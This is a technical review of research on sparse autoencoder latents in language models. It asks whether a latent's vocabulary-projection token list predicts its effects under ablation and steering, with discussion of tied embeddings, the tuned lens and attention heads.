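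Each latent's strongest example is a favourable case because the direct effect grows in proportion to the activation. A latent that moves its top token's logit by 2 at an activation of 50 would move it by only 0.2 at a more ordinary activation of 5.

A fairer test would score every latent on its own top tokens, keep the sign, match pairs on the activation as well as the length of the decoder vector, and draw texts from the whole range of activations. It could also use more of the projection than one token, for example by ranking the whole vocabulary by how far ablation lowers each logit and correlating that ranking with the projection's. The direct effect on a logit is the activation times the token's score, divided by the final scale, so one could also compare this predicted change with the measured one. The difference would show how much the later layers and the normalization contribute.

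### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested token lists by amplifying latents. They distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which mainly influence the tokens it generates. They measure each role with a score, and both scores use $\ell$, the top 20 tokens in the latent's vocabulary projection.

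The input score compares this list with the tokens that activate the latent. Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 sentences per latent from Neuronpedia and found the token in each sentence with the highest activation. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that are also on the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures what happens to the listed tokens when the latent is amplified. The model reads the neutral opening "In my experience," and Arad and colleagues add ten times the highest activation of any latent on that text to the chosen latent's activation. They then find the token on the list that ranks highest in the model's predictions. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary, they calculate

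$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

The output score $S_{\text{out}}$ is the value of $P$ with the latent amplified minus its value without amplification. The rank hardly matters in practice because Gemma 2's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th has its probability multiplied by 0.996. The output score is therefore close to the increase in probability of the most likely token on the list, and a single token out of 20 is enough for a high score.

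The output score depends on the projection, since the projection supplies the tokens. A high score means that strong amplification produces at least one listed token. A low score is harder to interpret, because the latent may have little effect, promote tokens that are not on the list, or promote the listed tokens too weakly to raise their probabilities noticeably. For example, if a token starts with a probability of one in a million, raising its logit by 5 brings that probability to only about 0.00015.

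Arad and colleagues illustrate the two roles with a pair of latents from Gemma 2. A latent in layer 8 has forms of "primary" at the top of its list. Its input score is 0.82 because it fires on that word, but its output score is only 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The latent does affect the output, but its list shows the word it represents rather than the word it promotes. A latent in layer 22 with forms of "hair" on its list has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With moderate steering, the model continued "She saw a" by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess. With stronger steering, it only repeated "hair".

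Input and output scores were computed for 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in total. Input scores tended to be high in the first half of the layers, where output scores were near zero. In the last third, input scores fell to near zero and output scores rose. Both were low in between. Few latents scored high on both.

Arad and colleagues suggest that latents in the middle layers may have intermediate roles. However, both scores depend on the latent's token list, so a latent with an uninformative list will score low on both, even if its activating examples or its effects are easy to describe. Low scores in the middle layers could therefore reflect a weakness of the projection there as well as the latents' roles.

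The latents that do score highly on both measures are particularly useful for reading token lists. One in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B has an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. The top tokens on its list are spellings of "contact" in several languages. When Arad and colleagues steered with it, the model wrote "lenses" repeatedly. That word is 18th on the list, so a dashboard with ten tokens wouldn't show it. Steering with another latent, which has forms of "mission" at the top of its list, produced "statement", and steering with a third, which has forms of "enter", produced "into".

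In each case, the word the latent seems to represent is at the top of the list, and the word it promotes is further down. To test whether this pattern was general, Arad and colleagues measured how often the top token on a list and the generated token occur together in ordinary text, relative to chance. Pairs from latents with high input scores occurred together much more often than pairs from latents with high output scores and low input scores. The average for the second group was below chance, probably because the model generated the top token itself, and words rarely follow themselves. The analysis covers only 100 to 200 token pairs per model.

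### Steering after filtering by output score

Arad and colleagues then asked whether latents with higher output scores are better for steering. They had the model continue 50 neutral openings for up to 20 tokens each, and tried 12 steering strengths per latent. They counted how often any of the latent's 20 listed tokens appeared in the continuations, then picked the strength that best balanced this count with fluency. They excluded strengths that produced more than three listed tokens per text on average, since such strengths tend to damage the text.

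Without any filter, a text contained about 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens on average. Keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number of latents at random had no significant effect. The filter also raised the average within the later layers, where it was about 0.8 before filtering, so the improvement does not come only from selecting latents in later layers.

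These gains are weak evidence that the latents are useful in general, because the filter and the outcome both depend on whether amplification produces the listed tokens. The result mainly shows that a measurement on one of the 50 openings generalizes to the other 49. It also shows that the token list poorly predicts the effect of steering for many latents, since even a low threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them.

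AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, is a more independent test because it doesn't count listed tokens. It gives each latent a concept, and a language model gives the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, how fluent it is and how well it fits the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. Wu and colleagues had found that steering with latents did much worse than simpler methods. The table shows some results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, including two methods that don't use an autoencoder. Prompting asks the model to include the concept, and LoRA trains a small set of extra weights on examples of it.

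| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents without a filter, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

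Arad and colleagues report that their filtered latents scored two to three times as high as the results Wu and colleagues published. But Arad and colleagues' unfiltered scores were already much higher than the published ones, possibly because they sampled different instructions or because the ratings are unstable. Filtering improved on this baseline by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

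The comparison with LoRA is also less favourable than it looks, because filtering drops the concepts whose latents scored poorly, while the published LoRA scores cover the full set. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't swap it for one with a better latent.

### Choosing latents without the projection

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, propose a criterion that doesn't use token lists at all. Their change in token confidence measures how much amplifying a latent changes the probability of the model's most likely next token. They define confidence over the $k$ most likely tokens as

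$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_{(j)}$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token. A lower value means a more confident prediction. The criterion is the value with the latent amplified minus the value without it, after a neutral opening. They use $k = 1$, so if the top probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the change is −1.1. The top token doesn't have to be the same one before and after. They keep latents with large changes in either direction, including those that make the model much less certain.

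They trained 90 autoencoders of five types on one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, a model from Alibaba. They then scored the selected latents with the AxBench method:

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that their criterion improves steering by 52.52% on average compared with the output score, but its scores in the table are 41%, 37% and 13% higher in the three models, an average of about 30%. The reported figure appears to be the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. Those gains are 146%, 133% and 104% for their criterion and 75%, 70% and 80% for the output score.

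The advantage isn't uniform either, since the output score did better for three of the 15 combinations of model and autoencoder type. For one type in Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.389 against 0.143. Wang and colleagues also tried several sets of latents for each autoencoder, some with only one to five latents in each direction, and kept the set that steered best. Picking the best of several small sets inflates the score, because some sets do well by chance. They used sets of the same size for the output score, but they don't make clear whether they also picked the best of several sets for it.

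Even so, the comparison is a reason for caution about relying on token lists to find latents for steering, because a measure that ignores which tokens change did better overall than one that checks the listed tokens. The choice of layers may have contributed to this result, since all three are in the middle of the network, where Arad and colleagues found that output scores tend to be low.

Another approach, used by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) in *Steering LLMs?*, labels latents from their inputs, using datasets in which each text already has a topic label. Each latent gets the label that best fits the texts on which it fires often, based on both how many of those texts have the label and how many of the labelled texts activate it. Steering with latents chosen by the full pipeline came close to LoRA on AxBench, but not to prompting. Latents chosen by only the interpretation part of the pipeline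 also had surprisingly strong effects on the concepts in their labels. This is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activating inputs are of little use for finding good latents to steer with. Their result may partly reflect poor labels.

Neither 2026 study tests the vocabulary projection, because neither checks whether the tokens on a latent's list become more likely. AxBench scores don't measure this either. The AxBench judge looks for a concept that usually describes the texts that activate a latent, so a latent that activates on business competition and promotes "war" would fail even if its token list were correct.

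### Why ablation and steering can disagree

Ablation shows what a latent contributes at the activation it reaches in a real text, while steering shows what the model does when the latent is far more active than usual, often in a text where it would otherwise be off. A token list can therefore correctly predict the effect of one intervention but not the other.

A list of promoted tokens may fail under ablation and pass under steering because the latent's normal contribution is small. Suppose a latent has a top score of 0.5, a typical activation of 4 and a final scale of 10. Removing it lowers the top token's logit by only 0.2. Adding 200 to its activation raises the logit by up to 10, which could make that token dominate the output. The list gives the correct direction of the effect in both cases, but steering greatly exaggerates how much the latent matters in ordinary text.

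The opposite can happen when later layers respond differently to large activations. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the latent switches from favouring "cat" to favouring "war" as its activation rises. The effect of ablating it at an activation of 1 would match its token list, but the effect of steering at 10 would contradict the list, as would the effect of a natural activation of 10. This is one reason to ablate over a range of activations.

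The "primary" latent shows how the two tests can give different results on a real list. Steering with it produced "school", so its output score was almost zero. Liu and Deng's ablation would measure how removing the latent changes the logit of "primary" after a text ending in that word. The decoder vector points towards "primary" in the unembedding, so the logit would probably change noticeably unless later layers cancelled the effect. The latent could therefore win the comparison with its paired latent even though its function isn't to predict "primary".

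The experiments also measure different outcomes. Ablation experiments usually measure one prediction, and a change in a logit may not change the text. If a token has a probability of 99%, lowering its logit by 1 still leaves it at about 97%. Steering experiments measure generated text, where each new token becomes part of the input to the next prediction. Once the model has written "hair", it is more likely to stay on the subject, so a small initial effect can grow. Jørgensen and Hansen fix the latent's activation at every token, including the beginning-of-text token, so attention heads can carry its effects between positions, while the projection covers only the position where the latent fires.

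When inserting a latent, Jørgensen and Hansen add back the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Arad and colleagues' formula passes only the edited reconstruction to the later layers, so the output changes partly because the unreconstructed part is missing. This may not matter much when the latent is set to ten times the highest activation, but it could at the weaker steering strengths.

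Signed ablations at natural activations better show what a latent does in ordinary text, while steering is the better test for someone who plans to steer. Ablation can also check the suppressed tokens at the bottom of the list, because removing the latent should raise their logits. Steering is less suited to this, since most suppressed tokens are already too unlikely to appear in the text. Neither Liu and Deng's ablations nor Arad and colleagues' scores included the suppressed tokens, so they provide no evidence about that half of a dashboard.

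## How the projection behaves in early and late layers

The vocabulary projection treats every layer as if it were the last, which does little harm at the end of the network. But a latent from layer 2 of the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B writes its decoder vector into the residual stream, which 39 more layers then read and change. Its token list can be noise, or a coherent list of words that the latent detects but does not predict.

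### Noise and echoes

The calculation returns ten top tokens even when the decoder vector has little to do with the rows of the unembedding, in which case the list is noise. If the scores were random draws from a bell curve, the highest of Gemma 2's 256,000 scores would be about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean and the tenth highest about 4, so even a meaningless list seems to stand out from the rest of the vocabulary. A better sign of noise is that the highest and lowest scores are almost equal in size, as they were for the latent labelled "managed dashboard projects". That latent came from layer 40, so late layers have noisy lists too.

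The second problem is that the list can echo the input, which is harder to spot because the list looks good. Suppose the current word is "coffee". The residual stream starts as the embedding of that word, which still makes up much of the stream in an early layer. A latent that fires on "coffee" helps reconstruct the stream, so its decoder vector will probably contain much of the embedding. With tied embeddings, "coffee" therefore comes first in the list, followed by words with similar embeddings.

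An invented example shows how much depends on the second matrix. In this example, the decoder vector is (1, 0, 0), the embedding of "coffee".

| Token | Embedding row | Score if the model reuses this row | Separate unembedding row | Score with the separate row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| tea | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8 | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
| shop | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0.9, 0, 0.4) | 0.9 |
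| table | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | (0.5, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.5 |

The tied model gives the list "coffee, tea", which matches the input, while the untied model gives "shop, table", which are plausible next words. The second list would be noise if training had not arranged the untied model's separate unembedding rows to produce it.

### Coherent lists by depth

Liu and Deng counted token-coherent latents in every layer, using their rule based on spelling, embedding similarity and entropy. They applied the rule to the usual projection and to an input-side version, which multiplies the encoder vector by the embedding matrix to estimate which tokens activate the latent. The table shows the average share of latents that pass and how that share changes with depth.

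| Model | Projection | Average | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B (tied) | Decoder and unembedding | 24.0% and 25.6% | high | low | high |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B (tied) | Encoder and embedding | 24.7% and 25.2% | high | low | high |
| Llama 3.1 8B (untied) | Decoder and unembedding | 20.8% | near zero | rising | over 50% in the last layer |
| Llama 3.1 8B (untied) | Encoder and embedding | 8.9% | very high | near zero | near zero |

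In Llama, the two measures cross at around layer 11, where both are below 1%. Liu and Deng conclude that Llama's early latents specialise in recognising input tokens and its late ones in predicting output tokens. Gemma's two curves look alike because its embedding and unembedding matrices are the same. If the same pattern holds in Gemma, the coherent lists in its early layers mostly reflect the input tokens those latents recognise.

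This explanation is plausible, but the comparison includes only two tied models from one family and one untied model. Llama and Gemma also differ in training and in dictionary size (32,768 latents per layer for Llama and 16,384 for Gemma). A cleaner test would train the same model with and without tied embeddings, and train the same kind of autoencoder on each.

The rule also favours latents that echo the current word. A latent that marks the current word as "coffee" will list "coffee", " Coffee" and "COFFEE", which are similar in spelling and embedding. A latent that predicts the words after "coffee" might list "shop", "table" and "beans", which are less similar in both and would often fail the rule. The near-zero share in early Llama therefore doesn't show that all those lists are noise. The check by the larger language model doesn't settle this, because Liu and Deng ran it on Llama's usual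 projection only from layer 16 onwards.

The input-side curve may partly reflect the length of the encoder vectors. Liu and Deng don't normalize these vectors, so the scores are small and the softmax over the top 100 is almost flat. Their entropy cutoffs for this projection range from 4.598 to the maximum of 4.605. Near the maximum, the criterion effectively tests how widely the scores spread, and the spread grows with the length of the encoder vector. If encoder vectors get shorter with depth, the share of passing latents would fall for that reason alone. The shape of the curve also depends more on the thresholds than the usual projection's does. When Liu and Deng varied them over the full range, the rank correlation with the original ordering of layers fell as low as 0.72 for one model, compared with a minimum of 0.95 for the usual projection.

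### How similar the encoder and decoder vectors are

Tied embeddings produce an echo only if a latent writes roughly what it reads. Liu and Deng measured this with the cosine similarity between each latent's encoder and decoder vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, the average is about 0.8 in a typical layer but about 0.55 in the early layers. Llama's average is much lower at every depth.

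Echoes should be common in the early layers, and the dip in similarity there does not rule them out, because a similarity of 0.55 is more than enough to produce one. Suppose an encoder vector points exactly along the embedding of "coffee" and the decoder vector has a similarity of 0.55 with it. If the rest of the decoder vector points in a random direction and all the unembedding rows have length one, "coffee" scores 0.55. The random part gives the other tokens scores with a standard deviation of about 0.014, because the stream has 3,584 coordinates, so the highest of them would be only about 0.06. Real rows are not random, and words similar to "coffee" will score higher than that, but "coffee" would still rank first by a wide margin.

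The averages cover whole dictionaries, so they don't show how similar the two vectors are for token-coherent latents. They do give a reason to project the encoder vector separately. If a latent in a tied model had identical encoder and decoder vectors, both projections would rank the tokens the same way, apart from differences caused by the normalization gains. The more the vectors differ, the more information the input-side list can add.

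### Descriptions from early token lists

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested whether a description written from a token list matches the text that the model generates under steering. On this output-based evaluation, VocabProj does worse in early layers and gradually improves with depth. The averages given earlier therefore combine weaker results from early layers with stronger results from late ones.

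A low score in an early layer doesn't necessarily mean that the token list is wrong. The evaluation can succeed only if steering with the latent recognisably changes the text, and steering with an early latent may not do that, however accurate its description. The same problem affects Arad and colleagues' output scores, which were near zero in the first half of both Gemma 2 models. The high input scores in those layers are what we would expect if the projection echoed the latent's input tokens in a model with tied embeddings.

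The echo should also make a token list better at describing what activates a latent in tied models, but the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues are mixed. On the input-based evaluation of residual-stream latents, VocabProj came close to descriptions from activating examples in Gemma 2 and fell well behind them in untied Llama 3.1. But in GPT-2 small, which also has tied embeddings, VocabProj scored only 23.7%, against 44.4% for descriptions from activating examples. Other differences between the models and their dictionaries evidently matter too.

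### Latents that detect a single word

The echo is easiest to study in latents whose input is known exactly. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines latents that respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". The study searched 3.9 million latents on Neuronpedia from six models: GPT-2 small, two sizes of Gemma 2, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. GPT-2 small and the Gemma 2 models have tied embeddings and Llama 3.1 does not, but the study doesn't report or account for this difference.

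To find these latents, Cho and colleagues looked at the 20 tokens that activate each latent most. A latent qualified if its second-strongest activation was at least 30% below its strongest, one word and its variants filled at least 60% of the 20 places, and the token began a word. In GPT-2 small, 364 latents qualified, 331 of them in layer 0. Cho and colleagues report a prevalence of 1.48%, but they divided the count from all 12 layers by the number of latents in one layer. The 364 latents are about 0.12% of all latents in the model.

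The decoder vectors of these latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.674 with the embedding of the token that activates them most, compared with 0.392 for other latents. For 89% of them, that token was also at the top of the vocabulary projection, compared with 12% of the others. Cho and colleagues take these results together as evidence that the latents connect the embedding to the unembedding. They don't name the model they used. In a tied model such as GPT-2 small, the two results measure nearly the same thing, because the embedding and unembedding share a matrix, so a decoder vector that points strongly towards a token's embedding also gives that token a high score in the projection.

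The 89% figure is still a useful warning. For a latent that detects one word, the first token on the dashboard will usually be that word, and readers can't tell from the list alone whether the latent also makes the word more likely to come next.

### Ablating them at every depth

Cho and colleagues then ablated single-word latents in every layer of five models, using seven sets of dictionaries, which gave 208 layers in total. They selected the latents by the decoder vector alone, calculating its cosine similarity with every row of the input embedding. They kept a latent if its best similarity was above 0.2 and it ranked in the top 1% of its layer for how much the best match stood out from the second best.

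The number of latents that qualify changes with depth much as Liu and Deng's input-side measure does, although this rule ignores spelling. In Llama, 328 latents qualify in layer 1, the most the rule allows, but only 28 qualify in layer 10 and one in the last layer. In Gemma 2 9B, the count is 157 in layer 4, 42 in layers 25 and 26, and 141 in the last layer. By both measures, Gemma has many token-like decoder vectors at both ends of the network, while Llama's match the input embedding only near the start.

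For each latent, the ablation measured how much the logit of the matching token fell, averaged over all positions where the latent fires in 4,096 short web texts. The drop was statistically significant in 178 of the 208 layers, compared with ablating other latents of similar activation. A significant drop can still be small, so the table compares these averages with the medians that Liu and Deng found for token-coherent latents in the same two models.

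| Model and layer | Average signed change, single-word latents | Median absolute change, token-coherent latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 5 | −0.012 | 1.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 10 | −0.009 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | −0.209 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 30 | −0.291 | 2.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 40 | −0.403 | 7.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 1 | −1.828 | not measured |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 5 | −0.585 | not measured |
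| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | −0.988 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | −0.414 | 3.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 30 | −0.108 | 4.64 |

In Gemma's early layers, removing a latent that promotes a token barely changes that token's chance of coming next (a drop of 0.012, which changes the odds by about 1%). We would expect this if most of these latents mark the current word, and it is the best evidence that the early lists of promoted tokens in a tied model reflect the current word rather than a prediction of the next one.

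The two columns are far apart partly because Liu and Deng used the text on which each latent fires most strongly, whereas Cho and colleagues averaged over every activation. But that difference applies at every depth, and the gap is more than a hundredfold at layers 5 and 10, compared with 4 to 18 times in the later rows. The gap is probably larger in early layers because latents there raise the token's logit in some contexts and lower it in others, so the signed changes cancel and the absolute ones do not. The two studies also selected different latents, so this can't be settled without signed results for the same latents.

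In Llama's two columns, token-coherent latents have larger effects in later layers, while single-word latents have smaller ones. This contrast makes sense because Llama's input embedding and unembedding are separate matrices. The study of token-coherent latents chose latents and target tokens through the unembedding, while the study of single-word latents used the input embedding. In late Llama layers, a decoder vector that resembles an input embedding is unusual. In late Gemma layers, choosing latents through the input embedding finds ones that predict the token, because Gemma uses the same matrix as its unembedding.

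One Gemma 2 2B latent from layer 22 is labeled "the word et" on Neuronpedia, but the token its decoder vector matches best is "al". The latent evidently helps to complete "et al.", and removing it lowers the logit of "al" by 0.38. The rule classifies it as a detector of "al", but "al" is the word it predicts.

The early Llama figures are harder to explain. Removing a layer 1 latent that matches a token lowers that token's logit by 1.8 on average, although Liu and Deng found almost no coherent lists there. Later layers may use the latent to make a word that has just appeared more likely to return, or Llama's embedding and unembedding matrices may be partly aligned despite being separate. Some of the effect isn't specific to single-word latents. When Cho and colleagues ablated the other latents with the most similar decoder vectors, the logit still fell by 1.3, compared with 1.9 for the single-word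 latents in the same experiment. An early latent with a noisy list can still affect the output.

### Differences between families of dictionaries

Cho and colleagues conclude that a latent's causal role depends on its dictionary family, a group of dictionaries that share a training recipe. Their main evidence is how often a latent's token recovers after they ablate the latent. They apply the logit lens to the residual stream at the same layer and count the token as recovered if its rank is at most 5 or at most twice what it was before ablation. Between 96% and 98% of tokens recover with the Llama Scope dictionaries, compared with 62% to 71% in Gemma 2 and 91% for Gemma Scope on Gemma 3. Cho and colleagues infer that other latents make up for a missing Llama Scope latent.

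However, no model in the study has both Llama Scope and Gemma Scope dictionaries, so tied embeddings may explain much of the difference. In early Gemma layers, the logit lens ranks the current word near the top because its embedding is still in the residual stream, and removing the latent can push the word far down the ranking. If the logit lens in early Llama already ranks the current word 40,000th, a fall to 50,000th counts as recovery. Redundancy also fits poorly with the effects on the final logits, which are much larger in early Llama than in early Gemma.

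Comparisons within one model are more reliable, and they also show differences between dictionaries. BatchTopK dictionaries keep only the largest activations across a batch of text. When Cho and colleagues found latents for the same token in a BatchTopK and a Gemma Scope dictionary, the BatchTopK latent tended to have the larger effect. The BatchTopK counterpart of the "al" latent in layer 22 lowers the logit by 2.72, seven times as much as the Gemma Scope latent does.

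The effect of ablating a latent also depends on how many latents can fire at once. In layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, ablating a single-word latent lowered the logit by an average of 0.152 when the dictionary allowed 25 active latents per token, 0.094 with 50, 0.060 with 75 and 0.036 with 100. When fewer latents can fire, each probably carries more of the residual stream. Latents from two dictionaries trained on the same layer could therefore have the same token list, yet ablating one could lower the logit about four times as much as ablating the other.

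### When an early list is right

Some early-layer token lists identify a real effect on the output. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B, removing a token-coherent latent changed its top token's logit more than at layer 10 or layer 20. It also changed the model's overall predictions more, with a median KL divergence of 0.036 at layer 5 and 0.016 at layer 10. Removing an unrelated latent active at the same position in layer 5 gave 0.0001. This difference persists through the 36 layers between layer 5 and the output.

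An echo can be consistent with this result, because later layers may use the latent to make the word on its list less likely, as in the earlier " freezer" example.

An early latent can also predict the next word directly. A transformer with no layers would multiply the current token's embedding by the unembedding, so the best it could learn is how often each token follows each other token. A full transformer still has this path, because the residual stream carries the embedding to the end. In a model with untied embeddings, a layer 1 latent that fires on "coffee" could promote "shop" through this path alone, and the vocabulary projection would describe it correctly.

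With tied embeddings, and ignoring the final scale, this path gives "York" after "New" the same score as "New" after "York". Both scores are the dot product of the two embeddings, with each coordinate multiplied by its learned gain. The path also tends to give a high score to a repeat of the current token, because every vector aligns with itself. The model can correct this only by adding something else to the stream, for example when the first MLP responds to "New" by adding a vector that points towards "York".

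From the first layer onwards, the stream in a tied model can contain both the current word and a guess at the next one, and a latent's decoder vector may mix the two. Arad and colleagues' latent for "contact", which had "lenses" in 18th place on its list of promoted tokens, looks like such a mixture. A reader who suspects that the top token just echoes the current word can look further down the list for words that commonly follow it.

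### Translating early layers with the tuned lens

Both problems arise because the projection skips the later layers, so one remedy is to learn a translation from each layer to the last. Belrose and colleagues introduced this method, the tuned lens, in 2023. For each layer, they trained a matrix and an offset so that the translated residual stream, multiplied by the unembedding, gives predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, give the form that the released code uses:

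$$\mathbf{h}'_\ell = \mathbf{h}_\ell + A_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell + \mathbf{b}_\ell$$

The code adds the result of the matrix to the original stream, which differs from the formula in the original paper. Anyone who applies a downloaded matrix to a decoder vector therefore has to add the vector back.

For a single latent, the offset drops out because it is the same whether or not the latent fires. Replacing the stream by the latent's contribution and leaving out the activation and the final scale gives

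$$\mathbf{s}_i = W_U\,\Gamma\,(I + A_\ell)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The ordinary projection is the case in which $A_\ell$ is zero. The translation can correct for any change of coordinates that the later layers make in the same way for every text. If they always turn a "coffee" direction into a "shop" direction, the matrix can learn to do the same. The translation should also reduce repetition of the current word. Reading an early layer of a tied model without translation tends to predict that word again, but the model rarely does, so training penalises the translator for it.

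How much correction the projection needs varies by model. Cho and colleagues compared the 50 main directions of the decoder vectors in neighbouring layers, scoring identical sets of directions 1 and sets at right angles 0. In GPT-2 small, layers 0 and 1 scored only 0.26, close to the roughly 0.22 expected from random directions, but later neighbouring layers scored above 0.9. In Gemma 2 2B, the first pair scored 0.23, and pairs after layer 5 averaged 0.51. Because the main directions keep shifting throughout Gemma, a token list from one of its middle layers probably needs translation more than one from GPT-2 does. Small shifts can still add up over many layers in GPT-2.

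The tuned lens has limits that matter more for a single decoder vector than for a whole residual stream. It is trained to make good predictions, whether or not it uses the same information as the later layers. Suppose two latents always fire together with equal strength, and the later layers use only the second, to promote "York". The translator receives only their sum, so it can attribute half the effect to each latent. "York" would then appear on both latents' lists of promoted tokens, although ablating the first latent changes nothing.

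The translator may also never learn what the later layers do with a rare latent's direction, because the latent contributes so little to the training objective. The latent labelled "dashboard", for example, fires on 0.003% of tokens. The matrix is the same for every text, so it can't represent a neuron in a later layer that responds to the latent only in some contexts.

Lawson and colleagues applied the tuned lens to sparse autoencoders for a different purpose. They trained a single autoencoder on the residual streams of all layers in models from Pythia, an open language model family. Each latent has one decoder vector for all layers, so its vocabulary projection is the same whether it fires in the first layer or the last. If later layers would treat that direction differently in the two cases, the projection gives a wrong reading of the latent in at least one of them.

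In a second version, Lawson and colleagues translated the activations with a ready-made tuned lens before encoding them, then reversed the translation after decoding. This autoencoder's decoder vectors are already in the last layer's coordinates, so multiplying them by the unembedding gives a translated token list directly. Lawson and colleagues expected more latents to fire at several layers, since the translation makes the layers more alike. They were surprised to find no clear increase, and their findings stayed much the same. They studied where latents fire and did not test whether the translation makes token lists more accurate.

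The Jacobian lens from 2026 can be seen as a successor to the tuned lens. It computes its matrix from the model's derivatives instead of fitting one to the outputs, so it does not attribute an influential latent's effect to another latent that merely fires alongside it. Averaging over contexts remains a problem.

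## Effects that reach the output through later layers

The Jacobian lens replaces the later layers with a single matrix, which gives their combined response but doesn't show which parts of the network produce it. A latent's indirect effects can pass through attention heads, MLPs and normalization steps, and later layers can compensate when an experiment removes the latent.

### Attention heads

An attention head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by a query matrix, and the stream at that position and every earlier one by a key matrix. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights on the positions that add up to 1. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies.

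A decoder vector in the stream can change the query at its own position, so that the head draws on different earlier positions. It can also change the key, so that later positions draw on this one more or less, or become part of what they copy. Liu and Deng measured the effects on queries and keys from the weights alone. For each head in the layer after the latent's, they calculate

$$\mathbf{q}_i = W_Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i) \qquad \mathbf{k}_j = W_K\,\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_j) \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

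The score $s_{ij}$ measures how strongly a query made only of latent $i$ matches a key made only of latent $j$, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Ignoring normalization and offsets, the head's score for a query position and a key position is the sum of $f_i f_j s_{ij}$ over all pairs of a latent $i$ active at the query position and a latent $j$ active at the key position. A pair with a score of 0.1 and activations of 5 and 4 adds 2 to the head's score, which multiplies the attention weight on that key position, relative to any other, by about 7.4.

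To find latents with a specialised role, Liu and Deng simulated a softmax in which every latent in the dictionary competes for each query's attention. They call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gives more than 95% of its attention to ten keys. A latent is a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. The table shows the share of latents that meet these thresholds and looser ones, averaged over layers.

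| Criterion | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query specialist, 95% threshold | 39.5% | 53.8% | 9.8% |
| Query specialist, 50% threshold | 59.3% | 72.8% | 21.1% |
| Query specialist, 25% threshold | 69.0% | 79.7% | 28.8% |
| Key hub, 25% threshold | 2.9% | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| Key hub, 5% threshold | 14.2% | 27.3% | 3.6% |

These figures probably exaggerate how many latents direct attention in ordinary text. Normalizing a decoder vector by itself gives it the size of a whole residual stream. If two latents each make up a tenth of the stream at their positions, their real contribution to the score is about a hundredth of $s_{ij}$. A lead of 10 over one competing key would give a key almost all the attention, but a hundredth of that lead, 0.1, would give it about 52%. Liu and Deng report that their main patterns are the same without the normalization, but that doesn't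 show that the percentages are accurate.

The gap between Gemma and Llama is also hard to interpret. Each Llama latent competes with 32,767 others, twice as many as in Gemma, so it is less likely to reach a 95% share. Liu and Deng also suggest that a larger dictionary may split one direction into two shorter copies, each with a lower score. But their formula normalizes each decoder vector, so a shorter length doesn't lower the score, and splitting lowers it only if the parts point in different directions.

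In Gemma 2, the raw attention scores are highest in the middle layers, where the fewest latents have coherent token lists. Within most layers, latents without a coherent list also score higher on average than those with one, although the two groups overlap heavily. The number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, which matches Gemma 2's alternation between heads that can attend only to nearby text and heads that can attend to all of it. A middle-layer latent without a coherent token list may therefore still have a definite role in attention.

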